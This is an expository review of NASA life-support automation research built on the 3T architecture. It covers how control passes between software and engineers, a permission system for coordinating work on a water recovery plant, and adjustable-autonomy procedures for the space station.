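Changing a setpoint left even more of the work to the software, which decided when to run the pumps to reach the target a person had chosen. The software could also change setpoints itself. The planner, for example, changed the airlock's gas setpoints when it was time to burn waste. Either a person or the software could also take a sensor offline for calibration or repair.

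Deciding how much of the software to suspend could be difficult. People had to do work the software could have continued if they suspended too much, but if they suspended too little, another procedure could still act on the same equipment, as in the unwanted shutdowns during manual tube purges. A person taking over a task therefore has to suspend every procedure that might interfere with it, which raises the question of who has permission to do so when several people are working.

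### Monitoring while a person is in control

Schreckenghost describes the gas transfer software as having separate monitoring and control parts. In manual mode the control part stopped issuing commands, but the monitoring part kept reading the sensors and issuing warnings. This protected the person from mistakes and let the software keep its record of the plant up to date.

An earlier 3T project shows how well software can follow manual work. Dorais and colleagues report that during two space shuttle flights, in November 1996 and February 1997, a version of 3T on the ground followed astronauts as they operated the shuttle's robot arm. The astronauts did not know about it, so they did nothing to help. The programmers had added procedures that checked the shuttle's data for signs that the crew had begun each operation. The software kept track even when communications dropped out or the crew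 skipped a procedure.

Manual work with the shuttle's arm was easier for software to follow because the arm's data contained signs of each operation. Most hand-operated devices in the water plant had no sensors to provide such signs. Schreckenghost acknowledges that following manual work may require more sensors and updates to the software's memory. Users of her interface could make such updates themselves by changing the sequencer's stored information about the plant.

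Dorais and colleagues imagined a Mars base where the software would also check a person's work. If someone began removing the evaporator's wick without first turning the evaporator off, the software would warn them. Neither test included this feature.

The designers also had to decide whether the software should ever block a manual command instead of only warning the person, and they chose differently for different equipment. The gas transfer software did not overwrite a person's commands while manual control was active, but the robot's software still enforced the arm's joint limits when a person was moving the arm.

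Both choices make sense. Nobody has a good reason to bend a joint past its limit, so blocking the command does no harm. A limit in a life-support plant may be wrong during maintenance, as the low-pressure shutdown was during a tube purge. But some limits should presumably apply no matter who is in control, such as the ban on injecting carbon dioxide into a chamber with people inside.

### A handover in both directions

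Kortenkamp and colleagues give the fullest account of a handover, the passing of control between software and a person, in their description of the robot project. When the user selects manual control on the screen, the sequencer brings its current action to a safe stop, then activates the skills for remote operation. The user can move a wireframe model of the arm to the desired position and send that position to the real arm. When the user switches back to automatic, the sequencer checks the arm's surroundings before continuing.

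The life-support papers describe most of the same steps, but for different events. The invented example below combines them, using the water plant's real five-step purge: start the feed pump, stop the recirculation pump, turn the outlet valve to reject, turn the process valve to purge, and turn the outlet valve to the tank. A purge is due, but an engineer suspects that the process valve is sticking and wants to test it first.

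| Step | What happens in the example | Where the sources describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend conflicting tasks | The engineer suspends the purge and any other procedure that commands the same pumps and valves. | Schreckenghost and colleagues, for the life-support tests |
| Reach a safe state | The software turns off both pumps. | Kortenkamp and colleagues, for the robot arm; Bonasso and colleagues, for failures in the water plant |
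| Let the person act | The engineer turns the process valve back and forth and leaves it at purge. Monitoring continues. | Schreckenghost and colleagues, for the life-support tests |
| Reread the actual state | The sequencer checks the pumps and valves. | Kortenkamp and colleagues, for the robot arm; Bonasso and colleagues, for restarts of the water plant |
| Skip finished steps | The recirculation pump is already off and the process valve is already at purge, so the sequencer leaves them alone. | Bonasso and colleagues, for restarts of the water plant |
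| Resume | The sequencer starts the feed pump, turns the outlet valve to reject and then to the tank, and continues the purge. | Kortenkamp and colleagues, for the robot arm; Bonasso and colleagues, for restarts of the water plant |

The return works in this example partly because the engineer did not move the outlet valve. The five-step method applies only when that valve is open to the post-processor. If the engineer had moved it, the sequencer would have needed another method for the new position. The purge would have failed if the programmers had not written one.

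Skipping finished steps can also change the order of events. In a normal purge, the outlet valve relieves the pressure downstream before the process valve turns. Here the process valve is already at purge, and the feed pump starts a few seconds before the outlet valve moves. That is probably harmless so briefly, but it could matter in a procedure where the order protects the equipment.

The sequencer also has to determine how much to check. An early version of the robot software periodically scanned the whole work area with cameras, which was slow and resource-intensive. The team replaced this with a procedure that looked for an object only when the robot was about to use it and either its recorded position was old or an action had just failed.

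The water software did something similar by checking each pump or valve just before commanding it. This is efficient, but it can miss a change elsewhere. If the engineer had opened a hand-operated bypass valve and forgotten about it, every device in the purge could have passed its check even though the water was going the wrong way. So the engineer would still have had to tell the software or a colleague about the bypass.

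The safe state also has to suit the task. Stopping the pumps makes sense for testing a valve, but staff clearing a nitrifier tube needed air flowing through it. For that job, a more useful handover leaves the equipment running and suspends only the automatic responses that get in the way, as the "staff purge" flag did.

### The blower and the heat exchanger

A person starts each of these handovers. In January 2001 Malin and Schreckenghost presented a simulation in which the software could start a handover itself. The simulation modeled three linked machines for recycling air. The first removed carbon dioxide, the second combined it with hydrogen to make water and methane, and the third split water into oxygen and hydrogen.

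In the simulated failures, either an air blower or a heat exchanger in the carbon dioxide remover switched off unexpectedly. The team had connected 3T to Livingstone, a diagnosis program from NASA's Ames Research Center that compared sensor readings with a model of how the equipment should behave. For the heat exchanger, the sequence went as follows:

1. The software had commanded the heat exchanger on, but the temperature did not drop across it.
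2. Livingstone concluded that the heat exchanger was off and notified the sequencer.
3. The sequencer asked a person to turn it back on.
4. Once someone had corrected the fault, Livingstone notified the sequencer, and normal control resumed.

When the blower stopped, the sequencer restarted it without help. The person could watch each recovery as it happened or review it afterward.

Malin and Schreckenghost do not explain why the two devices differed. They do say that a person had to tell the system the heat exchanger's state, so the software probably could not switch or sense it directly. If so, the division of work depended on how the engineers had connected the equipment, and a heat exchanger that the software could switch might not have needed a person.

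The person had to do only one thing while the software controlled the rest of the recovery, which is a much smaller handover than taking over the whole machine. However, the demonstration used simulated equipment and faults that the team had chosen in advance. It showed that the parts could work together, but it could not show how often the software would request help unnecessarily or fail to request it when needed.

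### Is it simpler to call a person?

Dorais and colleagues argue that it is simpler to design software that can call on a person than software that must handle every situation alone. They say rare situations take up a large share of the programming time and computing power in a fully autonomous system. A person can deal with many of these situations without special code.

The builders' general approach was still to design a system for full autonomy and then relax it tier by tier, starting at the top. This is compatible with leaving some tasks to people if full autonomy means handling all normal operations and expected faults. The saving then comes from not automating the cases that nobody can list in advance or that need manual work, such as repacking a damaged ion exchange bed.

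This seems right as a claim about programming. In the 2001 simulation, the recovery procedure for the heat exchanger needed little more than a message. But the plant then depends on that message reaching someone who can act in time, and several things can prevent that.

The software has to detect when it needs human help. Schreckenghost and colleagues list this as a challenge still to be met, because software should be able to distinguish a situation that requires no action from one for which nobody has planned an action. A sensor reading outside its limits is easy to detect, but a combination of normal-looking readings that the programmers never considered is much harder. Dorais and colleagues wanted to rely on people for rare cases of that kind. Software that has crashed cannot call for help, so the water plant needed watchdog timers.

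The message can also fail to arrive. In later tests of the post-processor, the team added a system that paged the engineer on duty. Schreckenghost and colleagues report that at about 5:30 one morning, communication with the equipment failed, and so did the battery in the team's only pager. Neither the engineer on duty nor the backup learned of the problem until they got to work and logged in. The team concluded that both engineers needed pagers. It also found that people relied on automatic paging so much that they had stopped phoning the engineers.

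The engineer then has to get to the equipment, and for some tasks, travel to the laboratory took up to half of the total time. For a crew on Mars, help from Earth would be even slower, because a radio signal takes up to 40 minutes to make the round trip.

The total delay must be shorter than the time the equipment can safely go without repair. Without an automatic alert, a pump failure just after one of the six-hourly checks could go unnoticed for nearly six hours, and the plant's bacteria could survive only five or six. A working alert would leave most of that time for travel and repair. Calling a person is therefore a reasonable plan when equipment can safely go without repair for hours, but a poor one when it needs a response within minutes.

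### Losing awareness and practice

The person who arrives also has to understand the problem. In their overview of the two tests, Schreckenghost and colleagues warn that people who take less part in daily operation may be less aware of what the plant is doing and may lose their skill at handling faults through lack of practice. They call this issue critical to designing such systems around people.

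Neither test measured a loss of skill. During the water test, the engineers became better at finding faults after about six months. But they were spending a lot of time tracing problems in new equipment and often had reason to look closely at the data. The warning about losing skill applies more to later users of a mature system, who seldom have to step in.

More reliable equipment can quickly reduce engineers' practice at handling faults. The water plant had about 25 hardware halts and five or six power cuts during the test. If four engineers had shared the duty equally, each would have dealt with about six halts and one or two power cuts. If the equipment had been twice as reliable, each would have had half as much practice. The remaining faults might also have been less familiar, because programmers would have written procedures for the common ones into the software.

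Awareness is easier to restore than skill. Schreckenghost's team recommended displays that summarize what has happened since the person last looked, match each automatic action with its intended effect, and use familiar names, such as "blower valve" instead of v0102. Toward the end of the water test, Bonasso and colleagues published the sequencer's tracking log on the web so that engineers could see remotely which procedures had run. The trial lasted two weeks and no important fault occurred, so it did not show how much the log would help in an emergency.

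An engineer can learn from a summary that a pump has stopped, but reading it gives no practice in restarting the plant. Bonasso's team expected future users to spend so little time at the controls that they would forget how to use them. The team suggested interfaces that let people discuss the plant's state in ordinary language. Such an interface might help someone find the right command, but that person would still have to judge whether to give it.

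The robot project offered another remedy: Kortenkamp and colleagues list gaining experience as a reason to take control of the arm, even when the robot is doing nothing wrong. Engineers in a life-support plant could likewise run an occasional purge by hand. Task-level settings would let them practice that one procedure while the software ran the others and checked for mistakes, whereas with a single switch they would have to take the whole plant off automatic control.

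## Preventing human and software commands from conflicting

During the water recovery test, an engineer who worked on the plant by hand usually told colleagues by phone or email. The "staff purge" flag kept one automatic shutdown from interrupting one maintenance job, but it did not stop a second engineer from starting incompatible work on the same equipment.

In 2004 Martin, Schreckenghost and Bonasso described a permission system for the water plant that was meant to coordinate people with one another as well as with the software. Martin and colleagues wanted to reduce three risks:

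- Someone's work is immediately undone or destroyed. An engineer might turn a valve to test it, for example, only for the sequencer to turn it back.
- One person interferes with another's work. Someone calibrating pressure sensors could get false results if a colleague changed the pressure by clearing a tube.
- The equipment ends up in an unsafe state, such as a pump trying to draw water from a blocked source. Two people could cause this without either making an obvious mistake, if one closed a valve and the other started the pump.

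### Manual, mediated and automated actions

In a manual action, a person operates the equipment directly, such as by turning a valve by hand. In a mediated action, a person instructs the software, which then operates the equipment. An automated action is one the software takes in normal operation, without an outside request.

The same job can be automated at some times and mediated at others. Sloughing the reverse-osmosis membranes was automated when the software did it on a schedule, and mediated when an engineer ordered an extra slough because water quality had dropped between scheduled ones. Other jobs had to be manual because the software had no motor or switch to do them with.

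The software can easily track mediated actions because they pass through it. For manual actions, Schreckenghost and colleagues suggest three kinds of evidence: a change in the data, the person's arrival at the work site, or the person's confirmation. But many hand-operated devices had no sensors, being near a pump does not prove that someone has repaired it, and people forget to confirm what they have done. The permission system relied on people to confirm their manual actions.

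### A personal agent for each engineer

The permission system was part of a larger group of programs called Distributed Collaboration and Interaction, or DCI. DCI gave each engineer a personal agent, a program that handled notices and requests for that user. *Supporting group interaction among humans and autonomous agents*, by Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues, describes the 2002 design, which had seven services. The first prototype had only three, for notices, tasks and the user's location. The service for requesting authorization came later.

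The agents chose which notices to send each engineer based on the engineer's role. Every week one engineer was responsible for problems that the software could not handle, and another was the backup. A third, who knew the equipment best, was the permanent coordinator. If the engineer on duty did not respond to a fault in time, the planner gave the job to the backup and notified both, so each knew who was supposed to fix it.

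Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and Hudson, in *Situation Awareness of Onboard System Autonomy* (2005), explain the rules behind the notices. Each rule specified a condition, such as a communication failure, and how to present the notice. For an urgent event, the agent might show a message on the screen if the engineer was logged in and send a page if not. When several rules matched, the agent used the most urgent treatment and every channel specified in any of them. Engineers could add preferences, but these could not override the organization's rules, so engineers could not silence alarms their job required them to receive.

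### From request to release

Engineers also used the personal agent to request permission to work on the plant. The report uses "authorization" to mean temporary permission to act on a stated part of the system.

 

1. **Request.** The engineer selects an activity, such as replacing the reverse-osmosis membranes. The personal agent sends the request to the authorization manager, a single program that records who holds which authorization.
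2. **Check.** The manager queries a second program, which predicts the activity's effects. This program goes through the steps needed to prepare the plant and finds which subsystems they would affect. It also compares the current state of eight valves and ten pumps with the state that the activity requires.
3. **Grant or deny.** If another authorization stands in the way, the manager refuses the request and shows the engineer the conflict. Otherwise it grants the authorization, and the engineer decides whether to continue.
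4. **Reconfigure.** The control software prepares the plant. When a step has to be manual, it displays an instruction and waits for the engineer to confirm that the step is complete.
5. **Act.** The engineer receives a message that the plant is ready and does the work.
6. **Release.** The engineer reports that the work is finished.
7. **Restore.** The control software goes back to its earlier configuration, and the manager frees the authorization for someone else.

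Authorization alone did not make it safe to start work. Martin's team used the word "commanding" to mean that authorization had been granted and the plant was ready for the work. For instance, an engineer replacing membranes first had to wait until the high-pressure pump was off.

The engineer needed authorization before preparation began because preparing the plant could itself disrupt someone's work. One manager kept all the records, so two people who made conflicting requests at the same moment could not both succeed.

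The designers put most of this work in separate programs so that it would not slow down the control software, which had time-critical jobs to do. The programmers still had to add three procedures for preparing the plant for manual work to the control software's library, because none had been needed before. The library already had a procedure for sloughing the membranes.

### The four supported activities

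The 2004 version covered four activities, two on the biological processor and two on the reverse-osmosis subsystem.

| Activity | Type of work | Configuration needed |
|---|---|---|
| Slough the nitrifier tubes | Manual | Water flowing through the biological processor; automatic shutdowns for abnormal tube pressure suspended |
| Slough the reverse-osmosis membranes | Mediated | Reverse-osmosis subsystem shut down |
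| Replace the reverse-osmosis membranes | Manual | Reverse-osmosis subsystem shut down; subsystems upstream and downstream on standby |
| Calibrate the biological processor's pressure sensors | Manual | Biological processor disconnected from the subsystems downstream and on standby |

For the nitrifier, the authorization served much the same purpose as the earlier purge flag. The flag had a timer, but the authorization lasted until the engineer released it, and Martin and colleagues mention no time limit. If the engineer forgot to release it, a colleague would discover the mistake only if they needed the biological processor and the manager refused their request.

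### The authorization rule

The manager grants permission for a part of the plant only if nobody already has permission for that part, anything inside it, or anything containing it. In the 2004 version, a "part" was either one of the four subsystems or the whole plant.

To put this in symbols, let Auth(a, x) mean that a person or program a holds the authorization for part x, and let Sub(x, y) mean that x is inside y. The symbol ∀ means "for every," ¬ means "not," and ⇒ means "implies." When b requests x, the manager grants Auth(b, x) if all of the following are true:

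- ∀a, ¬Auth(a, x). Nobody holds x.
- ∀a, ∀y, Sub(y, x) ⇒ ¬Auth(a, y). Nobody holds anything inside x.
- ∀a, ∀y, Sub(x, y) ⇒ ¬Auth(a, y). Nobody holds anything that contains x.

Suppose Ann asks to slough the reverse-osmosis membranes, then Ben asks to slough the nitrifier, and then Carla asks to install new membranes. Carla's job affects several subsystems, so she has to request the whole plant.

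| Request | Does anyone hold this part? | Does anyone hold something inside it? | Does anyone hold something containing it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: reverse osmosis | No | No | No | Granted |
| Ben: biological processor | No | No | No | Granted |
| Carla: whole plant | No | Yes, Ann and Ben do | No | Refused |

If Ann finishes first, Carla still has to wait for Ben. Once Carla has the whole plant, which includes the biological processor, Ben cannot get the processor back until she releases the plant. Martin and colleagues describe no waiting list, so Ann and Ben could in principle keep Carla waiting indefinitely by taking turns, though in a small team she would probably call them.

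The written rule requires that "no other agent" hold a conflicting authorization, but the formula covers every agent, including the one making the request. Suppose Ben has finished, and Ann finds a torn membrane while she still holds the reverse-osmosis subsystem. She needs the whole plant to replace the membrane. The written rule lets her have it because nobody else holds anything, but under the formula her own authorization blocks her. She must release it first, and someone else could take the subsystem before she asks again.

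It is unclear which version the software used. Both versions keep two people from holding overlapping parts. The formula is less convenient, but it could catch a person who requested a second, incompatible job after forgetting to release the first.

### Why the manager locked whole subsystems

Ideally, the designers would have let two activities run at once if the activities needed compatible configurations and no action in one affected a component or reading that the other also affected. Two people could then have worked on different pumps in the same subsystem.

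The software's models of the activities were too coarse to prevent conflicting commands. They included the positions of valves and pumps, but not the required pressures and temperatures or which automatic responses had to be turned off. They also covered only the preparation for manual jobs, not the jobs themselves. The team found that two activities could conflict even when their starting configurations were compatible.

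The manager locked an entire subsystem if an activity affected any part of it. If an activity affected more than one subsystem, or the flow of water between them, the manager locked the whole plant.

On that basis, replacing the membranes and calibrating the pressure sensors both seem to require the whole plant, while each of the two sloughing jobs probably requires only one subsystem. Of the four activities, the two sloughing jobs would be the only ones that could be done at the same time.

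Some of the refusals would be necessary, since nobody should slough the membranes while a colleague is removing them. But replacing the membranes and calibrating the sensors both put the biological processor on standby, so two engineers might have done both jobs during one standby period. If they had to take turns, the processor could be on standby longer, and its bacteria would have to wait longer for fresh waste to feed on.

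Martin and colleagues report that the cautious rule had not been a disadvantage in the few cases they considered. That is believable for a small team whose sensors seldom needed calibration. The disadvantage would grow with more people and more kinds of work.

### Emergencies and overrides

Engineers were supposed to wait if their requests were refused. Waiting could be dangerous if, for example, a nitrifier tube began to leak while Carla held the whole plant for a routine membrane change. More detailed models would reduce unnecessary refusals, but they would not help when a minor job really conflicted with an urgent one.

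The system could not force anyone to wait. Some mediated actions required a password, but anybody in the laboratory could walk up to the plant and switch off a pump. The manager also did not check whether a person was qualified for a job. The designers assumed that every user would be highly trained, and they cared more about coordinating people than controlling access. Engineers had good reason to cooperate because the system warned them of conflicts and helped them prepare the equipment.

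This made a dangerous lockout less likely, because Ben could always go to the leaking tube and stop the pump. But the rule protected people only from colleagues who also followed it. If Ben bypassed the system, the manager would have no record of what he was doing and might grant the same subsystem to someone else.

Each refusal included a list of the conflicting authorizations and the valves and pumps that were in the wrong state. The engineer could then ask whoever held a conflicting authorization to release it, or go ahead by hand knowing some of what might go wrong.

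Martin's team was also building an override and rules for notifying the people it affected. An override would be better than a bypass because colleagues would know about it. The companion paper from the same 2004 symposium says the system already let users override a refusal in an emergency, but it may have been describing the intended design, since Martin and colleagues treat the override as unfinished.

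Overrides make it harder to restore the plant afterward. Suppose the biological processor is on standby with its feed pump off so that Carla can change a membrane. Ben then overrides her authorization so that he can repair the leaking tube, which also requires the pump to stay off. If Carla finishes first and the software restores the earlier configuration, the pump will start while Ben is still working on the tube.

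Without overrides, the rule would prevent this case, because Carla and Ben could not both have permission to work on the biological processor. To allow for overrides, the team developed preliminary algorithms to determine which preparations the software could undo and which it had to leave in place for someone else. Here, the software would take the other subsystems off standby when Carla finished but leave the feed pump off until Ben was done.

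### The control software had no authorization of its own

The formula allowed for programs as well as people, but the control software did not yet request or hold authorizations. If the sequencer was in the middle of a critical operation, such as a purge, and nobody held the reverse-osmosis subsystem, the manager could grant it to Ann. She would see any valves and pumps in the wrong state for her job, but not that a purge was under way, because the check covered only hardware. Martin and colleagues planned to give the software explicit authorizations to prevent people from interrupting it unknowingly.

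Ann's authorization would not automatically stop the software from acting on her subsystem, either. The software suspended only the responses listed in the preparation for her activity. If the programmers had left a response off that list, the software could still undo her work.

Requiring the software to have permission for every action would create a different danger. If Ben forgot to release the biological processor and a pump failed that night, the software might be unable to shut the pump down. The designers would have to exempt some protective actions from the requirement or give the software an emergency override too, and then decide which of those actions a person could suspend during maintenance.

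### A year of use in the water laboratory

Engineers used DCI from January 2004 to January 2005 during a test of the post-processor. *Aiding Supervision of Automated Life Support Systems* (Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, 2005) describes this as a test of support for engineers supervising the equipment remotely. In their paper on situation awareness, Schreckenghost and colleagues report results for notices and summaries of events. They list command authorization among DCI's functions but do not say how often anyone requested it or how many requests the manager refused.

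There may have been few requests to count, because all four supported activities were on the biological processor and the reverse-osmosis subsystem, neither of which was part of this test. The year of operation therefore provides good evidence about the personal agents but little about the authorization rule.

Knowing what their colleagues were doing did help engineers. Between late January and April 2004, DCI reported three losses of communication in the control system, the last two of which were false alarms. Schreckenghost and colleagues explain that the coordinator could set off this alarm by accident while working on the control system. The engineer on duty learned to check a display of everyone's location and, if the coordinator was in the laboratory, to call before doing anything else.

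The display inferred a person's location from their most recent computer login, so someone who worked on a pump without logging in nearby would appear to be elsewhere. At first, it also showed people back at an earlier location when they logged out, but the team corrected this.

On 4 March 2004 the team simulated a fault without telling the engineers when it would happen. The engineer on duty was in an important meeting, and the backup was in another meeting off site. They still resolved the problem in about an hour. That would be soon enough for many faults in the water plant, but too long for an engineer with a leaking tube to wait for a colleague to release an authorization.

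In actual use, some important notices arrived up to ten hours late because engineers who had no other use for a pager forgot to carry it, turn it on or change its batteries. The team planned to try cell phones instead.

In the second half of the test, the team also had to restart DCI every 11 days on average, which usually interrupted it for less than ten minutes. That was minor for a service that sends notices, but an authorization manager would need to save its records before each restart. Otherwise, it could lose the record of a person still working on the plant and grant someone else access to the same equipment.

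## Procedures in which each step can be manual or automatic

The permission system coordinated people's work with software that already ran the water plant. On the International Space Station, people still issued most commands themselves by following written procedures. From about 2006, several of 3T's builders, working for the contractor TRACLabs, rewrote some of these procedures so that software could also execute them. A person could then choose whether a human or the software would carry out each step.

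*Managing Life Support Systems Using Procedures* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost, 2007) describes how NASA ran the station's life support at the time. Some onboard software protected the equipment, but ground controllers sent thousands of commands a year to calibrate sensors, check smoke alarms, replenish oxygen, and start or stop machines. The crew could have done most of these procedures, but NASA had ground controllers do them whenever possible.

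The procedure for activating the station's air equipment was nineteen pages long. First, the controller had to click through several display pages to find a power switch, press a button to close it, and check that the reading had changed to "Cl." The controller then returned to the text for the next instruction, which began with another search through the displays.

Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost report in *Procedures as a Gateway to Spacecraft Autonomy* that NASA had tens of thousands of procedures for the shuttle and the station. NASA stored the station's procedures in a computer format that recorded only how the text should look. A computer could display an instruction to close a switch, but it had no record of which command would close it.

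### A format for people and software

The group's new format, the Procedure Representation Language (PRL), kept the readable text and linked each instruction to the command or sensor reading it referred to. An author could also attach conditions to a whole procedure, a step or a single instruction.

| Condition | When the software checks it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Start condition | Before starting | The software waits until it is true |
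| Precondition | Once the start condition is true | If it is false, the procedure fails at once |
| Invariant condition | Throughout | If it becomes false, the procedure fails |
| End condition | Throughout | When it becomes true, the work is finished |
| Postcondition | After the work | If it is false, the procedure has failed |

Many of these conditions were missing from the written procedures because controllers learned them in training. Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues explain in *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures* (2008) that the hardware may require a certain order, such as closing an isolation valve before opening a flow valve. In other cases, the order only makes the steps easier for people to learn. The written procedure looks the same in both cases, so an expert had to tell the programmers which steps depended on each other.

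The author also marked each instruction as manual only, automated only or either. An action had to stay manual if the equipment had no electronic command for it or no sensor to show whether it had worked. NASA's flight rules could also reserve a decision for a person.

Within those limits, the person running the procedure chose among three settings:

- **Manual:** the person acts, using the ordinary controls, and tells the software when the action is complete.
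- **Consent:** the software requests approval and then acts.
- **Automated:** the software acts as soon as the conditions are met.

An instruction without its own setting took its step's setting, and a step without its own setting took the procedure's. Someone could therefore set an entire procedure to manual with one choice and then automate a few steps.

The group chose the three settings after interviewing flight controllers. Schreckenghost and colleagues trace the method to their earlier work with the shuttle's robot arm, in which each basic action had both a manual and an automated version where possible, but the consent setting was new.

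### Filling the distiller's cold loop

In 2007 the group wrote procedures for the Cascade Distiller System, a water recovery unit that Honeywell was building for tests at Johnson Space Center. The start-up procedure required coolant flow, normal vacuum pressure and a full feed tank. Its steps were to start the distiller at 1,200 revolutions per minute, apply a vacuum, fill the cold and hot loops, start the flow of product water, and wait for the product tank to gain weight.

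Filling the cold loop with deionized water was a separate procedure with a single step of five instructions. Kortenkamp's team describes what would happen if a person set that step to manual. The other two columns below are invented examples of how engineers might hand over more work as they came to trust the software.

| Instruction | All manual | Partly automated | Mostly automated |
|---|---|---|---|
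| 1. Apply a vacuum to the distiller | Person | Software | Software |
| 2. Open the valve to the product tank | Person | Software, with consent | Software |
| 3. Open the deionized-water valve | Person | Software, with consent | Software, with consent |
| 4. Wait until the cold loop is full | Person | Software | Software |
| 5. Close the deionized-water valve | Person | Software | Software |

With every step set to manual, the person would run the vacuum procedure and operate all the valves, but the software would still check the precondition that the distiller was turning at 1,200 revolutions per minute. The manual setting therefore kept some of the protection that engineers would have lost by switching the software off.

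After several good runs, the engineers might let the software apply the vacuum and monitor the loop as it fills, while still approving each valve opening. Requiring approval is poorly suited to closing the water valve, because water would keep flowing while the software waited for an answer. In the 2008 version, a refusal also made the software exit the procedure, which would leave the valve open.

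The procedure also had a 60-second time limit, after which it aborted as a failure. A person working through the displays could easily take longer. The published version is simplified and contains no instruction to close the water valve after an abort, so the full procedure would have needed one. Without it, the valve would have stayed in its last position, as the water plant's pumps and valves did when their controller crashed.

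### Trials of the new procedures

In the first trial whose settings the group describes, a switch tripped unexpectedly in a detailed simulation of the station's power system. A sixteen-step procedure diagnosed the cause and closed the switch again if that was safe. The group ran the procedure once with every step manual and once with eight steps automated, and reached the correct result both times. The second run seemed faster because the software checked many of the readings a person would have had to look up. Schreckenghost and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal and give no times.

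In about 2012, Kortenkamp, Bell and Schreckenghost timed two ways of carrying out a fifteen-step procedure by hand, using a simulation of the station's carbon dioxide removal equipment. They reported the results in *Adjustably Automated Ground Control Procedure Execution for ECLSS Systems* (ECLSS is NASA's abbreviation for environmental control and life support systems). The procedure took about six and a half minutes with the existing viewer and separate control displays, and about three minutes with a new viewer that put the live readings and commands beside each instruction.

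The automated version was no faster than the second manual run because the group had slowed it down so that a person could follow and intervene. The saving of three and a half minutes came entirely from the better display. Automation could still free a controller to do something else during those three minutes, but only if the controller did not have to watch every step.

By then the software offered more ways to intervene. A controller could insert a breakpoint, where the software paused for approval, or mark an instruction to be skipped. Controllers already attached notes to procedures telling colleagues to skip certain parts, and the new software let them do the same without changing the procedure. They could also restart a procedure at a chosen point after a failure, for example to resend a command.

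Crews then tried the procedures in a NASA habitat on the ground. TRACLabs' *Habitat Automation* describes four two-week missions, each with four people, that simulated a trip to a near-Earth asteroid. The crews used the procedures to operate simulated systems for carbon dioxide removal, temperature control and power. Partial automation gave them time for other tasks and lowered their error rate, which was already low when they worked manually. The summary gives no figures for either improvement.

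In *Effect of Automating Procedural Work on Situation Awareness and Workload*, Schreckenghost, Holden and colleagues (2023) tested 27 people in a simulated planetary habitat. The participants did all the work themselves, shared the actions with the software, or supervised while the software did them. They rated their workload highest for manual work and lowest for supervision.

The researchers had expected automation to make people less aware of what was happening, but they found no significant difference in how quickly or accurately participants answered questions during the work. That is encouraging, but a study of 27 people could miss a small effect, and a simulation session cannot show whether people lose their skills over months of supervising.

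In the same study, 15 participants (56%) preferred to share the work, 37% preferred to supervise, and only two people preferred to do everything manually. So most participants wanted the kind of mixed procedure the group had been developing.

### Why a person chose the setting

In some other systems, software could change who did a task. Schreckenghost and colleagues (2008) cite one in which either a robot or a person could start the change when the robot had a problem, and another that used a mathematical model to transfer control between people and software. In their own system, only a person could switch a step between manual and automatic.

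One reason was that NASA has to certify a procedure before using it and again after any change. PRL stored the manual and automated methods together, so NASA could certify both at once and controllers could later switch between them without changing the procedure. If software had chosen between the methods, reviewers would presumably also have had to check how it chose.

The group also wanted controllers to adopt automation gradually. In *Developing and Executing Goal-Based, Adjustably Autonomous Procedures*, Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost explain that operators could automate only the parts of a procedure they felt comfortable with, and could return a normally automated step to manual when they wanted to be more involved.

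The disadvantage is that a person has to anticipate when to be involved. If an automated step failed, the software stopped the procedure and marked the failure, but it could not assign the step to someone and continue. Schreckenghost and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike some robot systems, their approach did not include requests for human help. Stopping is reasonable when a controller is watching and the equipment can wait, but it would have been riskier in the water plant at night, when nobody was there.

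### Why the station kept simple controls

The procedure work automated what controllers already did, one step at a time. NASA had earlier considered supervisory control, in which a central computer adjusts the setpoints of several life-support machines so that they work well together. Jones (2019) writes in *Controls and Automation Research in Space Life Support* that NASA first expected the space station to have supervisory control but found it infeasible while designing the station in the early 1990s.

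Jones calls supervisory control "inadvisable" for the station and points out that an earlier system also did without it. That system, the first prototype recycling system that people tested in a closed chamber, dates from 1966. Its machines were not closely linked, and the chamber acted as a large buffer for oxygen, carbon dioxide and humidity. If a machine removed carbon dioxide a little too slowly for an hour, the concentration would change only slightly, so a computer was less necessary for coordinating the machines from minute to minute. The station kept similarly simple controls.

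Reliability was a more urgent problem on the station. The life-support equipment failed often and was hard to maintain, so NASA focused on improving the individual machines. Its 2004 specification for the station's water recovery system required the system to detect and isolate faults automatically, but NASA deleted the requirement in 2006 because it was too hard to implement.

Jones also compares life support with cars. Manufacturers have automated cars over decades of redesign, and about a billion are on the road, while the station's life-support system is the only one of its kind in operation. This difference helps explain why life-support automation developed slowly, but it does not show that automation would have worked badly.

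Boulanger and Jones raised a stronger objection in a 2003 paper, which the review summarizes. They argued that simple, low-level controls were adequate and that advanced software added complexity without clearly making the system more reliable. The water plant's history supports part of this argument, since corrupted messages brought down its control software and led to ruined membranes. But the software also detected failed pumps and kept the nitrifier tubes clear when staff could not keep up.

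The objection applies less strongly to automated procedures than to a central supervisor, because a controller could still set a step to manual and do it the older way, using the station's ordinary displays. But the new software was another thing that could fail, and NASA would have had to maintain it alongside the existing controls.

### Why autonomous software rarely flew

Most mission managers considered autonomous software an unacceptable risk, according to *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems* (Freed, Bonasso and colleagues, 2005). Even missions that used it did so in a limited way. The software for Deep Space 1 was meant to control the probe for the whole mission, but NASA reduced this to partial control during two non-critical weeks. NASA used another program on the satellite Earth Observing 1 only after the satellite had finished its main mission.

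Freed and colleagues find this distrust understandable. The software makes decisions that are hard to inspect, and it usually starts as a research product or is built for one mission. Software built for one mission is used for the first time on that mission. Airlines can test new flight software extensively in the air with pilots ready to take over, but spacecraft fly too rarely for that.

Errors in Deep Space 1's software also got past testing. Before the flight, researchers systematically explored a model of part of the software and found several errors in how simultaneous tasks interacted. Ordinary tests had missed them. An error of the same kind in a different part of the program caused the software to lock up in flight.

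### Long tests and distant missions

Freed and colleagues, who include two of 3T's builders, cite the water recovery test as an example of how software can earn trust. They say the life-support engineers left the software running unattended overnight after three months of operation. In an earlier account, the builders say the night shifts ended about a month after the full test began, so the three months may include some of the earlier work. In either case, the engineers lost confidence in the software when the power supply failed in 2000 and regained it after using the software.

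The test is also good evidence that long trials reveal faults that short ones miss, such as the memory leaks and the corrupted messages. It is weaker evidence that the software was ready for space, because nobody depended on the plant for drinking water. Staff could also replace damaged parts, while a crew far from Earth might have no spares.

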